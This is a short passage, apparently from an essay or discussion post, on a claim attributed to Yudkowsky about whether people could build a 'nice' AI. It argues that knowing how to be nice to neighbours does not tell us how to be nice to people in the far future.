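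The other claim is that people could build a nice AI, and the remaining gap matters more here. Yudkowsky includes nice agents only to the extent that someone could say how to be nice if paid a billion dollars to do it. For that much money, most of us could think of many ways to be nice to a neighbour, but we would know much less about how to be nice to people living a million years from now.
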